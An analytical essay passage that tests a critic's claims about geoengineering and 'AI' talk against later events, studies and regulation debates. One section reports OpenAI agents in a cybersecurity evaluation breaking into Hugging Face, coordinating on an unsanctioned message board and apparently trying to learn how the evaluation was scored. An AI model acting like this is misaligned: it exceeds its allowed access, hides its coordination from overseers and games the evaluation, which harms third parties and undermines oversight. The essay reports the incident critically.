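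### Tillerson's engineering problem

Carrico found the best supporting case a few months after the essay, in June 2012, when Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. Amor Mundi's *Exxon-Mobil's "Geo-Engineering" Discourse Is Just More Futurological Greenwashing* (2012) quotes him as saying of climate change that "it's an engineering problem and there will be an engineering solution". Tillerson also said that "we" would adapt, and Carrico asked who belonged to that "we", given how many people live on low-lying coasts or depend on a single harvest.

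The wording in the Council on Foreign Relations transcript is slightly different ("it has engineering solutions"), but the context matters more. Tillerson was talking about adapting to higher seas and to changes in where crops grow, not proposing to cool the planet. Carrico nevertheless treated the remark as geoengineering talk. The historian Andreas Malm seems to have done the same in *Fossil Capital*, where he cited it in a discussion of geoengineering, according to EconoSpeak (2016).

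The exchange is still a very good example of the two steps. A member of the audience had said that burning all the reserves Tillerson described would ruin future generations, and asked what he was going to do about it. The question was about what ExxonMobil should be allowed to sell, but Tillerson answered with one about which areas a few inches of sea-level rise would affect and how to adapt them. He also said that climate models could predict very little, yet he was confident that people would manage the consequences.

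The transcript also supports the link with deregulation, though less crudely than Carrico puts it. Tillerson left room for regulation, but as a technical service that the regulated companies help to design. He told the audience that "we don't like mandates", because they block innovation. On hydraulic fracturing, he wanted states to set the rules and opposed a single federal standard. ExxonMobil and General Electric had each put a million dollars into training state regulators, who could then check drillers against standards that the industry had published.

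Tillerson did make one openly political argument. He said that billions of people lacked reliable electricity or clean cooking fuel, and that their poverty was a more pressing problem than the climate. Carrico doesn't answer this argument in his post, though it needed an answer more than any other part of the speech.

### From talk to trials

Carrico's statement that no geoengineering existed was too strong even in 2012. Scientists had carried out about a dozen iron-fertilisation experiments in the open ocean since 1993, and a 2009 Royal Society report had compared the main methods, including tree planting and white roofs, and given rough costs. The experiments were far too small to affect the climate, and nobody has yet deliberately cooled the planet by a measurable amount, so Carrico is still right about full-scale projects.

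The field has grown a great deal since then, though outdoor work remains scarce. Harvard researchers cancelled a planned balloon experiment in 2024 without releasing any particles. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. Orbiting mirrors are also receiving research funding. Villellas (2026), in *The UK is funding research on a planetary sunshade of 5,000 spacecraft*, describes a fleet that would block about 1 per cent of sunlight, probably using material from the Moon. Its backers say it is 20 to 40 years away, roughly the sort of promise Carrico had in mind.

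Carrico also expected serious people to drop each proposal once they looked at it closely, but that hasn't happened with stratospheric particles. In September 2026 a leading scientist told a New York panel that the world should treat solar geoengineering as a serious option, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026).

Private firms fit Carrico's account better. Stardust, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026) described the technology as untested. A company with an untested technology has to promote the expectation of a market before it can sell the product.

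A smaller firm, Make Sunsets, releases balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. In 2011 Carrico called geoengineering "macro-greenwashing", the large-scale counterpart of green consumer goods, and Make Sunsets combines the two. The business hasn't been very lucrative. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

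### Whether the talk weakens support for cutting emissions

Carrico's central claim about geoengineering is that it distracts from ordinary climate policy. Some advocates say they want both, but Carrico replies that people busy discussing geoengineering aren't discussing that policy. Many climate scientists have had a similar worry. Jessica Wan of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography told O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, that people have typically seen geoengineering as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions.

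Researchers have tested for this effect in members of the public and mostly haven't found it. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo published an experiment with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. Some participants read about reflecting sunlight (solar geoengineering), while others read about climate change in general or an unrelated topic. They could then give money they had earned in the study to climate charities, follow links to petitions, and say whether they supported a carbon tax. Reading about solar geoengineering made no significant difference, and statistical tests gave evidence against any effect large enough to matter. In an earlier German experiment with more than 650 people, Christine Merk and colleagues found that participants who had learned about stratospheric particles spent more of their own money to offset emissions.

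However, the way geoengineering is presented may affect how people respond to it. In a 2019 American experiment, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues described geoengineering to some participants as a major solution to climate change. Those participants worried less about the climate and supported emissions cuts less. The effect was weaker when the text presented geoengineering as a small part of a larger response. Carrico mainly criticizes the first kind of presentation, so this result gives the argument some support.

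All three experiments measured what individuals did shortly after reading a text. Carrico's claim is also about governments and companies, which might use a future remedy as an excuse even if voters don't. Carbon removal may be an example. Many countries openly include it in their net-zero targets, according to Lazard's collection, although current use is small compared with the amounts the UN's climate panel says would be needed to stay near 1.5 degrees. A government that counts on removing carbon later can permit more emissions now. Finding out how often this happens would take a study of budgets and legislation, because survey experiments can't measure it.

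Supporters of research answer that ignorance is also risky. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, sets out 45 research activities meant to establish whether anyone could use stratospheric particles responsibly or whether the world should rule them out. Gruener says that the method is no substitute for cutting emissions and that money for studying it should come on top of climate spending. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that any decision would need better measuring tools, which engineered particles could help to build. This argument is reasonable, but it also supports buying engineered particles.

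The geographer Holly Jean Buck made a more political case for engagement in *After Geoengineering* (2019), arguing that if people on the left refuse to discuss these technologies, others will design them, and that the public should have a say in how such programmes would work and end. Carrico cannot easily dismiss this as an evasion of politics, because Buck starts from the questions about ownership and control that Carrico accuses geoengineers of avoiding.

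By Carrico's account, Chris Mooney objected to a different part of the argument, saying it was a stretch to call geoengineering a second stage of climate denial. Carrico used the phrase to distinguish first-stage deniers, who reject the science, from second-stage deniers, who accept it but deny that democratic government can respond. He defended it by citing Al Gore, who said that people often go straight from denial to despair and do nothing in either state.

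Some advocates do sound like Carrico's description. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss intervening in the climate. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the meeting, told Heatmap News (*Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026) that "we are screwed". He said that existing approaches could no longer lead to a safe climate, and called Donald Trump's second election "a nail in the coffin". But his pessimism is a judgement about how governments have behaved, and the United Nations now accepts that holding warming to 1.5 degrees is out of reach. Mooney's doubt therefore seems justified. Carrico wrote in 2012 that it "remains to be seen" whether people will organise in time, and if that question is open, a pessimist who thinks they won't isn't denying a known fact.

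## Carrico's account of AI talk, tested against AI in 2026

Carrico treats "artificial intelligence" much as he treats "geoengineering", as a way of talking that has survived repeated disappointments. In his shortest version of the argument, from the April 2016 thread that also contains his remarks on automation, Carrico (2016) wrote that "there have never been nor are there now any intelligent artifacts", and that people who call machines intelligent anyway do harm in three ways. They shift responsibility for dangerous devices from the people who own, design and use them to the devices. They invite sympathy for machines that have no claim to it, which helps fraudsters and war criminals. They also belittle the real intelligence of humans and other living beings, which weakens respect for their rights.

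The *Existenz* essay bases its advice not to expect a superintelligence "any time soon" on an argument about hardware. Many futurists took Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about chips, to mean that a machine as intelligent as a human must arrive, and a superhuman one soon after. Carrico answered that if AI's advocates misunderstand intelligence as badly as they seem to, Moore's Law is no more likely to produce such a machine than a growing pile of sand or abacuses is.

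In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, a reply to a 2015 newspaper article by the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, Carrico argues that AI's champions had promised a thinking machine for generations without delivering it. Carrico says some of them covered the failure by "raising its pitch and stakes", and began to warn that a superintelligence would soon end human history. The 2016 thread likewise treats "paradise or apocalypse" as two versions of one promise. Both make the product look more impressive than it is and suggest that ordinary politics hardly matters.

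### What machines can do

In 2013 Carrico wrote that AI's champions "have always only failed" when they expected it to arrive soon. In his reply to Bratton, he concedes that the project "has borne fruit", but either text would have left a reader badly unprepared for AI in 2026.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements exceed that limit, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In the December LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved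 within six months, during a wave of AI results.

Paid work shows a similar change. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

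The expectation of no progress was wrong. In autumn 2012, a year before the essay appeared, a neural network trained on two graphics cards won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that language models improve at a fairly predictable rate as developers give them more computing power, data and adjustable parameters. The comparison with a sand pile fails because training adjusts a network in response to its mistakes, while nothing rearranges sand that way as it accumulates. Cheaper chips let developers train networks on an enormous scale. Carrico was right that Moore's Law guarantees nothing by itself, but underestimated how far inadequate hardware had held the field back.

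Carrico's forecast that superintelligence wouldn't arrive "any time soon" has held up better than the scepticism behind it. An agent that falls short on more than half of its freelance jobs doesn't surpass people at everything. But thirteen years is already a generous reading of that phrase.

A commenter on Carrico's blog post *You Need A Singularity Like You Need A Black Hole* (2014) quoted a warning from a writer called Singularity Utopia, who said that the evidence showed "clear AI progress" and that critics would come to look very silly. The warning was easy to ignore because the same writer had proposed making denial of the Singularity a crime.

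Carrico's statement that no artifact is intelligent may still be true in a more demanding sense. In the *Existenz* essay, Carrico complains that AI's advocates overlook the "intuitive, social, bodily incarnated, historically situated" sides of human intelligence. In a July 2016 thread, Carrico (2016) traces the mistake to a habit of reducing life to computation, as when people call the brain a computer. Carrico adds in the April thread that an intelligent being has needs, and that recognising its intelligence means accepting responsibilities toward it. A proof about points in a plane is not evidence of intelligence in that sense, since a program can produce one without having needs.

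That defense limits what the argument can show. If intelligence means belonging to a world of bodies, needs and obligations, then denying it to a machine doesn't establish whether the machine can take somebody's job or break into a network. Forecasters were mostly talking about such abilities. The sand-pile argument works only if a machine without the social and bodily kind of intelligence must also lack those abilities, and developments in 2026 have made that assumption hard to defend.

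### "AI" as a marketing term

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in *The AI Con* (2025). Like Carrico, they call "AI" a marketing term, because it covers unrelated systems and sellers gain when buyers believe a product resembles a human mind. They recommend asking what exactly a company is automating, what goes in and what comes out, and who benefits. This is close to Carrico's advice about the noun "technology". They also treat enthusiasts and doomsayers as partners in exaggerating the machines' power. The resemblance doesn't require influence in either direction. Bender reached her position through computational linguistics, arguing that a model trained only on the form of text has no access to its meaning.

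The vagueness they complain of is real. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces the field's long habit of bold predictions partly to the "fuzziness" of its core theoretical assumptions and partly to "fake it till you make it" opportunism. A vague name helps a seller, but people can still test a particular system, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what the company calls the program that wrote it.

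Defenders of AI often reply that such critics don't understand the technology. The reply has some merit against Carrico, since he argues almost entirely from how people write about AI and seldom from how any system works. One of his aphorisms mocks coders who think their trade makes them philosophers. That is fair enough when the dispute is over what "intelligence" should mean, but knowing about programs helps when predicting what a program will be able to do in ten years.

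The same reply fails against Bender, who has spent a career on language technology. The better objection to *The AI Con* is that describing how developers train a model doesn't settle what it can do. Developers also now reward models for answers that can be checked, so training no longer consists only of predicting text. The Erdős result would also have surprised readers who took Bender and Hanna's "text extruding" label as a guide to ability.

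### Who takes the blame

Carrico's argument about responsibility is stronger. In the reply to Bratton, Carrico asks readers to imagine a bulldozer that swerves into a crowded street after its driver collapses. The bulldozer is dangerous, but calling it an agent would not help anyone understand the danger. Carrico makes the same argument about the 2008 financial crash, which some writers blamed on inscrutable trading programs even though bankers had chosen the programs and profited from them, and about "killer robots", which somebody always builds, buys and deploys.

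The most useful example is Facebook's automatic year-end album, which in 2014 showed the web designer Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year. Meyer generously called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty". Carrico replied that coders are people too, and that with a moment's thought they would have realized that some users had had a terrible year.

Companies do sometimes try to shift blame this way. When a passenger relied on wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

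California's case against OpenAI is a much larger test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. In suing the company, California is making essentially the same argument that Carrico made about Facebook.

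No court has ruled yet, but the suit is already evidence against the idea that talk of intelligent machines lets owners escape responsibility. Describing a machine as an agent can even add to its owner's liability, just as the owner of a dog known to bite has to take more care because the dog acts by itself. OpenAI did call the break-in a "warning shot", which fits Carrico's account because it leaves open who was responsible, but the company still faces the suit.

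The bulldozer is also a poor model for these agents. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Nobody would ask what a runaway bulldozer was after, but asking this about the agents helps explain why hundreds of them did the same forbidden thing, and it bears on what OpenAI should have foreseen. Investigators can discuss a machine's aims and still hold its makers responsible, and in this case they probably need to do both.

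### Sympathy for machines

At least one company has made sympathy for machines its policy. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective November 12, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Business Standard's article on the ban, *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026), also reports the opposing view of Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business and argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

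Carrico correctly predicted that people who build machines that converse like humans would start to worry about hurting them. Carrico also takes for granted that this sympathy is false, and in the reply to Bratton compares the machines to an abacus and a desk lamp. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. Nobody has a test that would settle the question, and neither the mathematical results nor the social definition of intelligence provides one.

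The commercial motive is also unclear. A rumour that a product might have feelings makes it sound impressive, which fits Carrico's account, but the ban also restricts paying customers. Suleyman has just as much to sell and says the opposite. He later objected that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, December 2026). The ban has no obvious connection with the fraud and war crimes that worried Carrico.

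The charge that AI talk belittles human intelligence is the hardest to test. Carrico's examples include a credit score that replaces human judgement about who deserves a mortgage, and a data profile that marks a person as a target for a drone. These are serious harms, but a bank may use a credit score just because it is cheap, even if nobody there thinks it is intelligent. Carrico also observes that masters have long called other people unintelligent in order to exploit them. That history seems a good reason not to base anyone's rights on intelligence, particularly once machines score well on tests of it.

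### Warnings as advertising

Carrico has granted that studying risks to human survival is sometimes useful, but objects that once somebody assigns a probability to a hostile superintelligence, it can be listed alongside tsunamis without anyone having to show that the idea makes sense.

Other critics have developed the suspicion further. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable resources, a Trojan horse for transhumanism. In this account, its leaders and funders replaced transhumanist optimism with talk of safety to become respectable. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy groups' talk of existential risk increases investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries.

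Warning that a product is dangerous can also advertise it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and the decision brought the model far more attention than its abilities would have. The company released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

As a general explanation, though, Carrico's account does not fit the timing of the warnings. If they were compensation for failure, they should have been loudest when the field was doing worst. In 1951, before the field had any failures to compensate for, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war came in May 2023, six months after the successful launch of ChatGPT. Many of the signatories ran AI companies, which is a reason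 to discount their word. Others, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, had less to gain. A warning can also be right even if it helps to sell something.

### Companies that ask for rules

If futurology exists to justify deregulation, company heads should be saying that rules would slow progress. The industry's lobbying often fits that prediction. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive toured the world calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws.

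Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't fit this pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. Governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it.

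Carrico's account predicts the lobbying against rules fairly well, but it predicts Amodei's proposal badly. Carrico could answer that the proposal is another set of options written by established actors, like the drilling standards that ExxonMobil helped to shape. But if the account treats companies as self-serving both when they fight rules and when they request them, it no longer predicts anything about regulation.

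The contents of the plan are a better guide. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would ask for rules that it could easily meet but newcomers couldn't. Compulsory testing might work like that. The waiting period would not, because it would fall hardest on whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Still, proposing a law commits a company to little, and what Anthropic does when a bill is close to passing will be stronger evidence.

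Sacks's charge ought to trouble Carrico's readers for another reason. Both men treat the warnings as self-interested, but Sacks was attacking a plan for stronger public control of industry, which Carrico wants. Teaching the public to hear every warning as a sales pitch may end up helping the companies that would prefer no rules.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Carrico argued that people who watch for malevolent machines overlook the real risks of computing, such as surveillance and automated trading. The complaint became common after ChatGPT's release. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Hanna and Bender made the same case in *Scientific American* that year.

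*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for such distraction in 10,800 people. The experiments ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States, and in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with the story's opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

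The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both studies that used that scale. But they didn't consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the third study, every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

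One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

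The experiments make a large immediate effect on ordinary readers unlikely. But a few headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage, and, as with geoengineering, experiments on the public can't show whether governments are distracted.

If the warnings are a sales pitch to the public, they also seem to be a poor one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the scenarios. The paper, which includes a test of messages on 1,063 people, finds that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Carrico could reply that the pitch is for investors, who may like to hear that a technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, but no experiment has yet tested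 the warnings on investors.
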